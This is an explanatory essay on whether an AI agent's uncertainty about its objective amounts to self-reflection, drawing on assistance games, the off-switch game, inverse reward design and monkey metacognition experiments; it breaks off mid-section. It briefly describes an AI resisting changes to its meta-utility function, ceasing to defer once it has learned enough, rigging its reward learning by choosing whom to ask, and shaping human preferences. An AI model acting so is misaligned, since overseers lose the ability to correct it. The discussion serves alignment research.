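# Does uncertainty about one's own objective count as self-reflection?

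## What is a posterior over an objective, and what would self-reflection add?

Some proposed artificial agents are designed with reward uncertainty, which means they have a probability distribution over several possible goals rather than one goal fixed in advance by their designers. They revise the probabilities as they observe people. The idea comes from AI alignment, the research field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people want. It is useful there because an agent that is uncertain about its goal has a reason to keep learning from the people around it and, in some circumstances, to let them stop it.

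"Humble" and "questioning its own purpose" are descriptions that normally apply to a person who is examining herself. Whether they also fit such an agent depends on what its probabilities are about and on what self-reflection consists of. Few authors have dealt with both questions together.

### From a known reward to a distribution over rewards

The usual starting point is the Markov decision problem, a model of choice over time. It has five parts: the states the world can be in, the actions open to the agent, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less, and a reward function that assigns a number to each state. The agent takes the reward function as given and looks for the policy (a rule that picks an action in every state) with the highest expected total discounted reward. The computer scientist Stuart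 Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, calls this the standard model of AI and objects to it because people can seldom state their objectives completely and correctly.

An agent may know everything in the model except the reward function. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed how such an agent could infer a distribution over reward functions from someone else's behaviour. The learner starts with a prior, the probabilities it holds before seeing any evidence, and then watches an expert act. It assumes that the expert favours actions with high long-run value, choosing each with probability proportional to exp(αQ), where Q is the action's value under the expert's reward function and α expresses how far the learner trusts the expert to choose well. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the observed actions to give a posterior,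 the learner's updated probabilities. A distribution suits the problem better than a single best guess because behaviour is rarely consistent with only one reward function. In one small example in the paper, at least three quite different reward functions explain the same policy.

A common shorthand is to write all the candidate reward functions in one form, with an unknown reward parameter θ whose value determines which of them is the true one. Reward uncertainty is then a posterior spread over more than one value of θ.

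### The assistance game

Ramachandran and Amir's learner is a spectator. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put the learner and the person into the same game and paid them both by the same reward function. Their name for the model was cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL; most later work speaks of assistance games. The parts are these:

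- a set of world states s;
- a set of actions aH for the human and a set of actions aR for the robot;
- the probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions;
- a set Θ of possible reward parameters, and a shared reward function R(s, aH, aR; θ);
- a starting distribution over pairs of a state and a θ;
- a discount factor.

Play begins with a draw from the starting distribution. The human observes θ and the robot does not, though both know the distribution it came from. At every step, both players see the state and each other's actions, and both receive the reward R(s, aH, aR; θ). The robot's policy can therefore depend on anything it has seen, but not on θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ. An ideally helpful robot therefore needs to keep its probabilities for θ,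 but no record of how it arrived at them.

Researchers are still developing new versions of the model. *AssistanceZero* (2025) scales it up to an environment with about 10^400 possible reward parameters. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues let θ change from one round to the next, so the assistant has to track a person's changing preferences.

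Take a robot that tidies an office. It considers two hypotheses about the woman who works there: she wants her desk cleared, or she wants it left alone. It gives each a probability of 0.5. Then she throws away an old draft. The robot reckons that she would do this with probability 0.8 if she wanted the desk cleared, and with probability 0.2 if she wanted it left alone. Bayes' rule gives

P(cleared | draft thrown away) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8.

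The robot now assigns a probability of 0.8 to "she wants her desk cleared" and 0.2 to the alternative. The posterior matches the 0.8 used in the calculation only because the prior was even. If the robot had started at 0.2, the same draft would have brought it to 0.5. All the inputs to the calculation are about her: what she might want, and how she would behave if she wanted it.

The posterior can depend heavily on the second of those ingredients, the model of her behaviour. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, study a person and a robot who build one of two shapes out of blocks. Placing a block at the side is the only best move for the first shape and one of two equally good moves for the second. If the robot assumes that the person builds as if alone, and starts with probability b on the first shape, seeing this move can raise that probability to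 at most 2b/(1 + b), however rational it takes the person to be. From a start of 0.25 the probability reaches at most 0.4, and the robot goes on to help build the second shape when the person wants the first.

A more sophisticated robot does not have this limit. It assumes that the person has anticipated how a simpler robot would update, and has chosen the move that will convey the intended message. Its inference therefore includes a robot's belief, as something the person is reasoning about. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac offer this as a way to infer goals faster, which does not settle whether it gives the robot any representation of itself. The desk robot does not model the person's reasoning about a robot's beliefs.

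### When the uncertainty makes no difference

An agent that is unsure of its objective often behaves no more cautiously than one that is sure. If the agent can get no further evidence about θ, it can replace its distribution over reward functions with the average reward function under that distribution and act exactly as before.

Ramachandran and Amir give a short proof. Fix a policy π. Its expected total reward from a state s is a weighted sum of the rewards in the various states, and the weights w(s, π) depend on how often and how soon the policy visits each state. They do not depend on the rewards. So, writing V for the total and E for the average over the agent's distribution,

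E[V(s, π)] = E[w(s, π) · R] = w(s, π) · E[R].

The policy that does best on average is the policy that does best for the average reward function.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues apply the result to assistance games with an example in which a robot makes paperclips and staples. The parameter θ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much the human cares about paperclips relative to staples, so p paperclips and q staples are worth θp + (1 − θ)q. The robot can make 90 of one item or 50 of each. If it starts with every θ equally likely, the mean is 1/2, so 90 of one item are worth 45 in expectation and the mixed batch is worth 50. The robot therefore makes the mixed batch. A second robot that was certain that θ = 1/2 would do the same, so an observer could not tell the two apart.

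Now suppose the human goes first and makes two items. She makes two staples if θ is below 1/3, two paperclips if it is above 2/3, and one of each in between. If the uncertain robot sees two staples, its posterior is uniform between 0 and 1/3, with a mean of 1/6, so 90 staples are worth 75 in expectation. The case of two paperclips is symmetric. The robot's output is worth 75, 50 and 75 in the three equally likely cases, or about 66.7 on average. The certain robot learns nothing from her choice and still makes its mixed batch, which is worth 50.

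So the averaging trick fails as soon as evidence can arrive, because it leaves the machine unable to respond differently to different evidence. For Russell, the main difference between the standard model and his alternative is that in his, the machine keeps receiving information about preferences while it runs. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) rely on the same point in *The Off-Switch Game* when they treat a person's decision to switch a robot off as evidence about what that person wants.

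In the closed case, where the agent can learn nothing more about its objective, the spread of its posterior has no effect on its conduct. However uncertain the agent is, it acts as if it were sure that the average objective was the right one. This complicates the question of self-reflection, because if humility is a matter of conduct, uncertainty about θ is not enough to make an agent humble.

### What self-reflection would add

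Psychologists and philosophers distinguish first-order from second-order representations. A first-order representation, such as "the left line is longer", is about something other than the agent's own mental states. A second-order representation, or metarepresentation, such as "I am unsure whether the left line is longer", is about a mental state. In *From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition*, the philosopher Joëlle Proust (2019) adds that second-order representations require concepts, including a concept of oneself.

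What the woman wants is itself a mental state, which complicates the desk robot example. In *Two Concepts of Metacognition*, Peter Carruthers distinguishes metarepresentation directed at oneself from metarepresentation directed at others, which people use when they read other minds. If the robot represents her wish as a wish, it is reading her mind, whereas self-reflection requires metarepresentation directed at oneself.

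Metacognition is, roughly, cognition about one's own cognition, but researchers use the word in two ways. Some take it to mean "knowing what one knows", which is second-order by definition. Others, including Proust, define it as the ability to monitor and control one's own cognitive activity, and leave open whether this requires any second-order representation. Carruthers illustrates the difference with a memory test that subjects may decline. A person might explain afterwards that she took the test whenever she could recall what had been on the screen, which is a report about her memory. But the rule she followed may have been just "take the test if X was on the screen", with an image from memory filling in the X, and that rule is about the screen, not her memory. Whichever definition is better, an agent's behaviour can depend on its state of knowledge even if the agent has no thought about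 that state.

Probability theory can make the contrast more precise. In *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, Fleming and Daw (2017) model a subject who judges whether a stimulus is moving left or right and then reports how confident she is. In their first-order model, a single internal signal determines both her choice and her confidence, which is the posterior probability of the direction she chose. In their second-order model, her choice and her confidence are based on distinct signals. She infers the state her own decision system was in from the confidence signal, the action she has just taken, and some knowledge of how noisy the two signals are. Fleming and Daw point out that this is the same computation as judging how well somebody else has performed.

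Their subject is perception, but the models carry over to the desk easily enough. If the robot stands at 0.8 and decides to clear up, its confidence that it has decided rightly is also 0.8. This is the first-order case: the figure about her doubles as a figure about the decision, and the robot has computed nothing new. To reach the second-order case it would need variables that stand for its own workings, such as the chance that its camera mistook a shopping list for a draft, or that its tidying routine settled on an answer too early. With those it could conclude, from its own action and a second look at the same scene, that it had probably made a mistake. (It could also conclude this if she fished the draft back out of the bin. In that case, though, it would only have changed its mind about her.)

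Self-reflection might mean any of four things here, and an agent could have some of them without the others.

The most modest addition would be a representation of one's own uncertainty. The robot would have to be unsure whether she wants her desk cleared and also represent the fact that it is unsure. *Judgments of agency are affected by sensory noise without recruiting metacognitive processing*, a study of how far people feel in control of their actions, makes a similar distinction. It treats giving less weight to a noisy cue as first-order, and a judgement as metacognitive when it requires a representation of one's own sensory noise.

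Having a self-model requires more. The agent must represent its own states, workings or history and use that representation in its reasoning, as the robot does when it takes into account that it has misjudged her twice this week.

Introspection is a way for an agent to learn about its own internal states. Stricter definitions also require that outsiders cannot learn about those states in the same way.

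Reflective endorsement means assessing one's own motives or values and either standing by them or rejecting them. A robot that did this would ask whether it ought to serve her wishes at all. Learning which hypothesis about the desk is true would not answer that question.

There is a simple argument that an agent with a posterior over its objective is reflecting on itself in at least one of these senses. The value of θ determines which function the agent acts to maximise, so an agent that is unsure of θ is unsure what it is supposed to pursue, and that looks like a question about the agent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use similar language in the off-switch paper when they recommend giving machines uncertainty "about their objectives".

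The first reason to answer no is that θ describes what someone else wants. In their paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, Hadfield-Menell and the same three colleagues remark that a robot should learn from people's behaviour that they want coffee without coming to want coffee itself. They give the robot a "fixed objective of optimizing reward for the human". It is never in doubt about that objective, only about what the human finds rewarding. On this view, the desk robot's move from 0.5 to 0.8 is an inference about the woman at the desk, like a forecaster's about the weather.

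## Is the objective in the posterior the agent's own or someone else's?

When the desk robot raises its estimate of the chance that the woman wants her desk cleared, it starts clearing. What it infers about her determines what it works towards, whereas a forecaster who raises the estimated chance of rain from 0.5 to 0.8 does not start trying to make it rain. This is why people describe the robot as uncertain about its own objective.

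"Its own objective" can mean two things. One is the robot's standing aim, which is to maximise R(s, aH, aR; θ) whatever θ turns out to be. An assistance game has no variable for the possibility that the robot should be doing something else. The other is the particular reward function that the true θ specifies, such as one that ranks a clear desk above a cluttered one. This function is the robot's target, and the robot is uncertain about it. But it also describes what the woman wants, which leaves open in what sense it is the robot's own.

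### One quantity with two names

Both readings appear in the off-switch paper. In its game, a robot R can take an action at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait while a human H decides whether to switch it off. R does not know Ua, the utility of the action. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduce Ua as H's "type", a private fact about her, and attribute R's deference to uncertainty about her preferences. But they also write that R has more reason to consult H the more uncertain it is "about its objective", and they attribute its acceptance of correction to uncertainty about "its utility function". In a passage on system design, they mention uncertainty about "R's preferences", where the argument seems to need H's preferences.

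The proofs hold whether Ua is called the human's utility or the robot's, because the two players share a payoff. If the action goes ahead, both receive Ua; if the robot is off, both receive 0.

However, the explanation of the result does depend on Ua being the human's utility. If lightning sometimes tripped the switch instead of a person, the robot would learn nothing about the action from being switched off, and it could always do at least as well by acting immediately or shutting itself down. The robot gains from waiting because the human knows something about Ua that it doesn't, and uses that knowledge to decide whether to switch it off. The paper recommends uncertainty about machines' "objectives", but this works only if the machine treats the objective as something another party can judge better.

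Russell keeps the two readings further apart. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* he repeats three principles from his book *Human Compatible* (2019):

1. The machine's only objective is to maximise the realisation of human preferences.
2. The machine is initially uncertain about what those preferences are.
3. The ultimate source of information about human preferences is human behaviour.

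Here "objective" means the standing aim, and the uncertainty is about the preferences. A few lines later, Russell returns to the looser usage and describes the second principle as being about "uncertainty about objectives". He writes that people are entitled to pursue their own objectives and machines are not. He also compares the robot with an employee whom an employer has to motivate, and says the main difference is that the robot "has no interests of its own".

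An employee who is unsure what a client wants still has her own wages and career to think about, so it is easy to separate the client's objective from hers. The robot in Russell's comparison has no such concerns. If it only ever works for the client's preferences, one could reply to Russell that they are the only objective it has.

### The meta-utility function and its target

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, has separate terms for the two levels. *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on Arbital, a website that explains alignment ideas, describes an AI that begins with three candidate utility functions and gives each a probability of 1/3. The AI also assumes that people tend to act in ways that do well by whichever candidate is correct. The probabilities and this assumption make up the AI's meta-utility function, written ΔU. Yudkowsky calls whatever ΔU points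 to its ideal target.

Yudkowsky's *Ideal target* gives the example of an AI whose meta-utility function assigns chocolate a utility of 8 in worlds where the sky is blue and 5 in worlds where it is not. The sky is in fact blue, so chocolate has a utility of 8 in the ideal target. An AI that had never seen the sky would be unsure how much utility its own target assigns to chocolate, but only because it was unsure about the sky. The example involves no human preferences. An agent can therefore be uncertain about a target that is, in a reasonable sense, its own, even when all of its uncertainty is about the external world.

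Yudkowsky's definition allows the target to be either the utility function in the actual world or the expected utility function after the agent has taken in all the evidence it could get. The two usually agree, but they differ for an AI in a windowless room that gives a blue sky a probability of 0.5 and can never check. If chocolate is worth 8 when the sky is blue and 5 when it isn't, its value is 8 in the actual world, where the sky is blue, but 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 5 = 6.5 on the evidence available to the AI. The second figure depends on the AI's starting probabilities and on what it can find out, so it is partly a fact about the AI.

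The target can also differ from what the person wants. The Arbital article uses V for what people actually value and T for the utility function that ΔU would arrive at after all the evidence. Designers hope that T and V are the same. But suppose the desk robot assumes that the woman wants to be rid of everything she throws away, when in fact she often throws things away in a temper and regrets it. The robot may become confident of a T that is not what she wants. It is then mistaken if its posterior is about her wishes, but it may be right if its posterior is about whatever ΔU picks out. An assistance game does not show this difference, because by definition the robot is scored by the same parameter that the human knows.

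According to Arbital's article, an AI would, other things being equal, resist having its ΔU changed to one with a different target, just as an AI with a constant utility function would resist having that replaced. (This is part of the problem of fully updated deference, the worry that an agent will stop deferring once it can learn what it needs by watching.) But the AI would let evidence change its probabilities among U1, U2 and U3 without resistance. If an agent's own objective is what it protects from outside change, then its own objective is ΔU, which it is not uncertain about.

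### The objective as a hidden part of the state

A formal reason for regarding θ as an external quantity comes from a standard model of decisions with incomplete information, the partially observable Markov decision problem (POMDP). A POMDP is a Markov decision problem in which the agent cannot see the whole state of the world, so it receives observations and keeps a probability distribution over the states it might be in. Rohin Shah and colleagues showed in 2020 that if the human's policy is fixed, finding the robot's best response in an assistance game is the same as solving a POMDP with one agent. *AssistanceZero* relies on this result. Converting the game to a POMDP takes three steps.

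- Combine the visible state s with the parameter θ into one larger state (s, θ). The robot sees s and not θ.
- Treat the human as part of the environment. In state (s, θ) she takes action aH with probability πH(aH | s, θ), and the robot observes what she does.
- Define a single reward function on the larger states: R′((s, θ), aH, aR) = R(s, aH, aR; θ).

The robot knows R′ completely. Its uncertainty is now about which state it is in.

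The desk is either cluttered or clear, and she wants it either cleared or left alone, which makes four possible states. Suppose clearing a cluttered desk is worth 1 if she wants it cleared and −1 if she wants it left alone, and doing nothing is worth 0. The robot knows all these values. If it thinks there is a 0.8 probability that she wants the desk cleared, it expects 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6 from clearing, so it clears the desk. It would use the same kind of calculation to decide whether to throw away a box if it were sure of her wishes but unsure whether the box held rubbish or china.

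In the original assistance-game paper's proof, the human's policy is not fixed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a coordinator who sees only what both players can see and gives each of them a rule for acting. The human's rule specifies what she does for each value of θ she might have observed. The coordinator's problem is a POMDP with |S| × |Θ| hidden states, one for each combination of world state and reward parameter. The posterior over θ in this problem belongs to the coordinator, who is neither the human nor the robot.

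The objectives researchers have used for θ also look external. In the building game of *AssistanceZero*, θ is a plan of a house, a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks that the human can see and the assistant cannot. The same paper suggests that for a programming assistant, θ could be a set of tests that the finished code should pass. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues call what the human observes "a latent state of the world". In Shah's *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, a robot infers people's preferences before it has seen anyone act. It looks at how they have left their surroundings and infers what they would not want disturbed.

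The reduction shows that an agent can handle uncertainty about its objective as ordinary uncertainty about a fact, but it doesn't show whether that fact is about the agent or someone else. A hidden state can be part of the agent itself. For example, engineers could add a variable for whether the robot's own camera is faulty, and it would enter the mathematics in the same way as θ. Whether the fact is about someone else depends on what fixes θ. In an assistance game that is the human, who observes θ and acts on it, while nothing the robot does can change it.

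### What an observer could know

A researcher who doesn't care about the state of the desk could watch from behind a glass wall. If she had the same prior as the robot and the same model of how the woman behaves, then seeing the draft go into the bin would also raise her probability that the woman wants the desk cleared to 0.8. She and the robot would have the same posterior, and the only difference would be that the robot is about to act on it.

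This observer test applies the formal work on assistance games, but the researchers do not themselves make this argument about self-reflection. The test depends on Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's observation that, because both players know the starting distribution, either can compute the robot's posterior after any sequence of moves, given a particular human policy. The woman could work out that the robot is at 0.8, but that is its belief about her, and she already knows the answer.

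The test is not enough as it stands, because an outsider's ability to hold the same posterior shows only that the agent has no special access to the matter. A doctor and her patient can both give a probability of 0.8 to "this patient has an ulcer", and the proposition is still about the patient's own body. We also have to check whom the shared proposition is about. The researcher's proposition, "she wants her desk cleared", does not mention the robot, so with this addition the test does support the external reading. On this reading, the robot's connection with θ is that it uses the posterior to choose.

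The researcher could also form a belief that mentions the robot, such as "this robot will clear the desk". For that she would need the robot's posterior and its values for each outcome, but not the true θ. This weakens the argument that θ is the robot's own because it determines what the robot pursues. What the robot pursues at any moment depends on its posterior, and θ affects its conduct only through evidence, and sometimes not at all. For example, if the simpler of the two block-building robots starts with more than two-thirds of its probability on the wrong shape, it will complete that shape whatever the person does. In such a game, θ remains the person's goal and never becomes the robot's.

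### People who do not know what they want

The best argument that the objective is the agent's own starts with people. A woman who has never eaten durian, a strong-smelling fruit, does not know whether she likes it. She is uncertain about her own utility function, and nobody would say that she is only inferring an external quantity.

The economist Richard Cyert and the statistician Morris DeGroot (1975) modeled this situation in Bayesian terms in *Adaptive Utility*. A person has a prior over an unknown parameter of her own utility function, and she revises that prior as she experiences the results of her choices. Suppose a familiar fruit is worth 6 to her, and durian is worth either 10 or 0 with equal probability. If she will eat only once, she should choose the familiar fruit, since durian is worth 5 in expectation. If she will eat twice, she should try durian first. At the second meal she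 can have durian again if she liked it, for 10, or the familiar fruit if she didn't, for 6, which averages 8. Her expected total is 5 plus 8, or 13, against 12 for eating the familiar fruit twice.

Her calculation has the same form as the robot's, with an unknown parameter in a utility function, a posterior over its values, and a reason to gather evidence before committing to a choice. A defender of the "own" reading can argue that if her uncertainty about θ is uncertainty about her own objective, then the robot's uncertainty about θ is uncertainty about its own objective too. The defender can add that the robot's standing aim, "Maximise R, whatever θ is", does not rank a clear desk above or below a cluttered one until it is combined with probabilities for θ, and that whatever determines the ranking is plausibly the agent's goal.

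The comparison shows that the same mathematics applies no matter whose utility function is in question. The two cases still differ, because her own tastes fix the parameter in her utility function, while another person's tastes fix the parameter in the robot's. A father choosing a birthday present is more like the robot. He may be very unsure what his daughter would like, and what he buys depends on it, but he is sure of his own tastes and of his wish to please her.

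"The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit" (Chan, Hadfield-Menell, Srinivasa and Dragan, 2019) describes a model that includes both uncertainty about one's own objective and uncertainty about someone else's. A person repeatedly picks from several options, like a gambler facing a row of slot machines, without knowing how rewarding each one is to her. She learns this from the rewards she receives. A robot that is trying to help her sees which options she picks but never sees the rewards. Both are uncertain about the same reward function, but only she learns about herself by resolving that uncertainty. A posterior over θ can therefore be about the person who holds it or about somebody else, and we can't determine which from its spread or the way it changes.

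Work on decision software has long taken the robot's side of this arrangement for granted. In *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, the unknown is the utility function of a particular user on whose behalf the software must choose. Boutilier (2003), in *On the Foundations of Expected Expected Utility*, examined the rule that such software usually follows. For each decision d, it takes the expected utility under each candidate utility function u and then averages over the candidates:

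EEU(d) = Σ P(u) · EU(d, u).

Boutilier pointed out that the answer depends on how one writes down the utility functions. In ordinary decision theory, multiplying a utility function by 10 doesn't affect decisions, because the function still expresses the same preferences. But it can change the decision when that function is averaged with others. The desk robot expected a utility of 0.6 from clearing the desk. If the utilities under the hypothesis that she wants the desk left alone are multiplied by 10, the robot expects 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−10) = −1.2 and leaves the desk alone, even though both hypotheses still describe the same wishes.

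The robot therefore needs a rate for trading off "cleared" against "left alone", and it can't learn that rate by watching which one she chooses. The designer has to supply it, along with the prior and the model of her behaviour. If anything in the calculation is the robot's own rather than hers, it is these three inputs, together with the standing aim that the robot does not question.

### When the agent's instructions are the evidence

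In the designs described so far, the evidence about θ comes from what people do or what they leave behind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes an agent whose evidence is the reward function its designer gave it. The paper treats that function as a proxy for what the designer wanted, one that worked in the situations the designer had in mind. Here θ stands for what the designer meant.

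The agent estimates how likely the designer would have been to write this proxy if a given θ were true. The likelihood is higher when the behaviour that the proxy produces in the training environment scores better under that θ. Suppose the desk robot's designer gave it a point for each item removed, and tested it only on desks that held nothing but waste paper. On a real desk, the robot finds a passport. The hypotheses that removing passports is good and that it is terrible predict the proxy equally well, since neither would have made any difference in the tests. The robot's posterior about passports is therefore as wide as its prior, even though the proxy offers a point for removing one. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues pair such a posterior with a cautious planner that avoids options that score badly under some plausible hypothesis. The caution has to come from the planner, because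 an agent that only averaged over the hypotheses would act on the mean value of removing a passport.

The agent in inverse reward design comes closer to examining itself than the agent in an assistance game does, because its evidence includes the proxy, which is part of the agent. But it treats the proxy as a possibly faulty expression of what the designer intended, so it is still uncertain about the designer's intention. An engineer with a copy of the proxy and a record of the tests could reach the same posterior, and would describe it as a view about what the designer meant.

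### When the agent can influence its objective

*Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (Armstrong, Leike, Orseau and Legg, 2020) studies agents that learn a reward function and act on it in a single run. It defines a learning process as any rule that turns the agent's history of actions and observations into probabilities over reward functions. This definition does not guarantee that there is an independent fact about θ, or that the history reveals it.

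Suppose the desk robot has the rule "my objective is whatever the first person I ask tells me". It already knows that the woman would tell it to leave the desk alone and that her manager would tell it to clear the desk. It also knows that it can earn 10 points under her instruction but only 6 under the manager's, because some of the clutter is locked away. The robot will therefore ask the woman. It learns nothing from her answer, and by choosing whom to ask, it has chosen the objective that is easier to satisfy.

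Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process unriggable if the agent's policy cannot change the expected reward function it leads to. They call a process uninfluenceable if it works only by learning facts about the environment, with a fixed link from those facts to reward functions. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and the converse holds when the set of possible environments is rich enough. Processes without these properties can lead an agent to refuse to learn, or to choose actions that are worse by every reward function under consideration.

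When the robot can influence the process, the observer behind the glass can no longer ignore it. To predict which objective the robot will end up with, she has to predict whom it will ask. The question "what will my objective be?" is therefore partly about what the robot will do. In this respect, the design comes closer to a question about oneself than an assistance game or inverse reward design does.

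However, influencing an objective is not enough to make it the agent's own. Russell lists as an open problem for his approach that AI systems might have an incentive to change human preferences to make them easier to satisfy. If the desk robot gradually persuaded the woman to like a cluttered desk, it would have influenced θ, but θ would still be what she wants. The robot that chooses whom to ask also doesn't need to examine itself. It can plan around the fact that asking her leads to one reward function and asking the manager leads to another, much as it plans around the fact that a cup will break if pushed off the desk. Whether it must also represent itself as the one who will have that objective is a separate question about first-person representation.

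In any case, the requirement that Armstrong and colleagues set for a good design discourages self-directed questions. They want the learning process to be uninfluenceable, meaning that the agent learns its reward function by learning about its environment. If designers follow this advice, facts that the agent's choices cannot alter will already settle its true objective, as in the basic assistance game.

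## Is being uncertain the same as representing that one is uncertain?

Even if θ is only a fact about the woman at the desk, the robot's uncertainty about that fact is a state of the robot. If an agent must in some way register that it is uncertain for its uncertainty to guide its conduct, then such an agent has a modest kind of self-reflection. Comparative psychologists, who study the minds of different species, have debated for more than twenty years whether monkeys must register their uncertainty to act on it, drawing on experiments. They were not writing about assistance games, so the conclusions below about the desk robot are applications of their positions.

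### A monkey that can decline

In the opt-out task, a monkey at a screen makes a discrimination whose difficulty the experimenter can vary, such as classifying a box of pixels as dense or sparse, or touching the longer of two lines. A right answer earns a reward, and a wrong one leads to a "time out", a dull wait before the next trial. The monkey can also choose a symbol that skips to the next trial at once, with no reward and no wait. Carruthers and Williams (2019) report in *Comparative Metacognition* that most macaques choose this symbol more often as the discrimination gets harder. According to *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes*, animals typically need many hundreds of practice trials before they show this skill.

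The desk robot could take a similar test. Give it three options: clear the desk, put a "do not touch" sign on it for the cleaners, or go on to the next office. Clearing and putting up the sign are each worth 1 if they match what the woman wants and −3 if they don't, and going on is worth 0. If p is the probability that she wants the desk cleared, then

- clearing is worth p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3, which is above 0 only if p is more than 0.75;
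- the sign is worth (1 − p) − 3p = 1 − 4p, which is above 0 only if p is less than 0.25.

The robot clears the desk when p is 0.8, but goes on to the next office when p is 0.7, as it does whenever p lies between 0.25 and 0.75. Over many offices, it would decline most often where the clues were most ambiguous, as the macaques do.

Smith, Couchman and Beran (2012), in *The highs and lows of theoretical interpretation in animal-metacognition research*, start from the fact that people feel uncertain and know when they do not know. Smith and his co-authors see an emerging consensus that animals share "functional parallels with humans' conscious metacognition". Defenders of this reading also point out that people who take the opt-out task decline in much the same pattern as macaques, and that these people say they declined because they felt uncertain.

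A monkey might only have learned a rule about the stimuli, such as "touch the third symbol when the two lines are nearly equal". Langland-Hassan, in *Unwitting Self-Awareness?*, describes how researchers have addressed this worry by introducing new kinds of stimuli that the animal has never associated with the opt-out key. The animal immediately uses the key sensibly with these too. The desk robot would also pass this test, because its rule for declining depends on p and not on what desks look like. If the right pattern of declining, together with transfer to new cases, is enough for metacognition, the desk robot has metacognition.

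However, that conclusion seems generous for the desk robot. At 0.7 it expects −0.2 from clearing and −1.8 from the sign. By the averaging result for closed cases, a robot certain of those two values would also go on to the next office. One decision to decline therefore does not show that the robot is uncertain, let alone that it represents itself as uncertain.

### Above and about

Carruthers explains the monkeys' behaviour without metacognition. He argues that beliefs and desires vary in strength, so a monkey that only weakly believes that the left line is longer will be less drawn to touching it. In the comment that introduced his two concepts of metacognition, he says the mechanism involves feeling. The monkey rehearses pressing a key, appraises the action as unlikely to succeed, and feels bad about it, which makes the opt-out key look better by comparison. Carruthers and Williams call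 this an appraisal of risk. The monkey declines because it is uncertain, but it doesn't need to think about its uncertainty.

They also answer the evidence from people's explanations. People are practised at explaining behaviour by mental states, so someone who has just declined a trial will correctly say that she did so because she was uncertain. That doesn't show she was aware of her uncertainty when she declined. Even if she was, the uncertainty alone might have caused her to decline.

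The argument depends on the difference between a process being *above* another, which means monitoring or controlling it, and being *about* another, which requires representing it. Attention, for example, controls perception, but nobody regards attention as a form of thinking about perception. Carruthers and Williams count only processes that are about others as metacognition, though they allow for crude representations. A person can think "that might be dangerous" about a shadowy shape without recognising that it is a bear. An animal might similarly represent its own uncertainty without having a concept of uncertainty, but it would still have to represent the uncertainty.

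The desk robot has one routine that infers what the woman wants and another that chooses an action. The choosing routine is above the inferring routine, since it takes p as input and decides what happens next. But it uses p only as information about how likely she is to want her desk cleared. On Carruthers's view, then, the robot is uncertain, and may decline to clear the desk because of that, without representing its uncertainty.

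An explicitly stored probability need not represent the uncertainty of the system that stores it. A printed forecast that gives an 80 per cent chance of rain is explicit, but it is about rain. The robot's p is a number in its memory that another part of the program reads, whereas a monkey's degree of belief may be only a tendency to act. This difference in storage does not make the robot a better candidate for representing its own uncertainty.

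### The capuchins

For a while, capuchin monkeys looked like evidence against Carruthers. In *The Psychological Organization of "Uncertainty" Responses and "Middle" Responses*, Beran, Smith and colleagues gave six capuchins two versions of the density task. One version let them make a "middle" response to stimuli of intermediate density, and the other let them decline difficult trials. According to the review *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, the capuchins used the middle response effectively but rarely declined trials, even when mistakes brought penalties.

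*Metacognition is prior* (Couchman, Coutinho and colleagues, 2009) argues from this result that declining a trial takes more than first-order learning. Capuchins are good at first-order learning, as their use of the middle response shows. If declining took nothing more, they should have managed it, but they did not.

Carruthers and Ritchie suggested that capuchins might simply be less sensitive to risk. Suppose the reward counts as 1, skipping as 0 and the time-out as −c, where c is how much the animal dislikes waiting. A guess that succeeds with probability g is worth g − (1 − g)c on average, so skipping is better only if c is greater than g/(1 − g). For an animal guessing at random, that threshold is 1 with two options (g = 1/2) and 1/5 with six (g = 1/6). An animal that dislikes the wait half as much as it likes the reward should therefore always guess in the two-option task but sometimes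 skip in a six-option task.

Later experiments supported this. Carruthers and Williams recount that capuchins began to decline difficult trials when they had to choose among six items instead of two, so that a guess was rewarded less than 20 per cent of the time instead of 50. In *Closing the Gap in Uncertainty Monitoring between Rhesus Monkeys*, Beran, Perdue and Smith had monkeys look for the largest of six stimuli. All the rhesus macaques selectively avoided the hardest trials. Most of the capuchins sometimes declined, but less often than the macaques.

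The six-item results defeat the argument from capuchins, because an animal may fail to decline only because guesses are rewarded often enough. But they do not establish the first-order reading, since an animal that sensed its own uncertainty and weighed it against the stakes would also decline more often when guesses were rewarded less often. Beran, Perdue and Smith suggested that capuchins may differ from macaques in their aversion to risk rather than in their sensitivity to signals of uncertainty, so both species may have such signals.

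The same thing can happen with the desk robot. If a mistake is worth −1 instead of −3, clearing is worth 2p − 1 and the sign is worth 1 − 2p. For any p, at least one of these is 0 or more, so the robot never needs to go on to the next office. An experimenter who compared the two robots might conclude that only one of them could monitor its uncertainty, even though they differ in only one number and would have the same posterior at every desk.

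### Declining and reporting in the same people

If declining a trial depends on awareness of one's uncertainty, people who decline at the right moments should also be good at judging how confident to be. Nicholson, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Relationships between implicit and explicit uncertainty monitoring and mindreading*, tested this in 21 autistic adults and 22 neurotypical adults of similar age, sex and IQ. They included autistic people because autism often involves difficulty reading other people's minds. Carruthers, one of the researchers, thinks people use the same faculty to know their own minds. He had predicted that people with such difficulties would judge their uncertainty less well but still decline sensibly.

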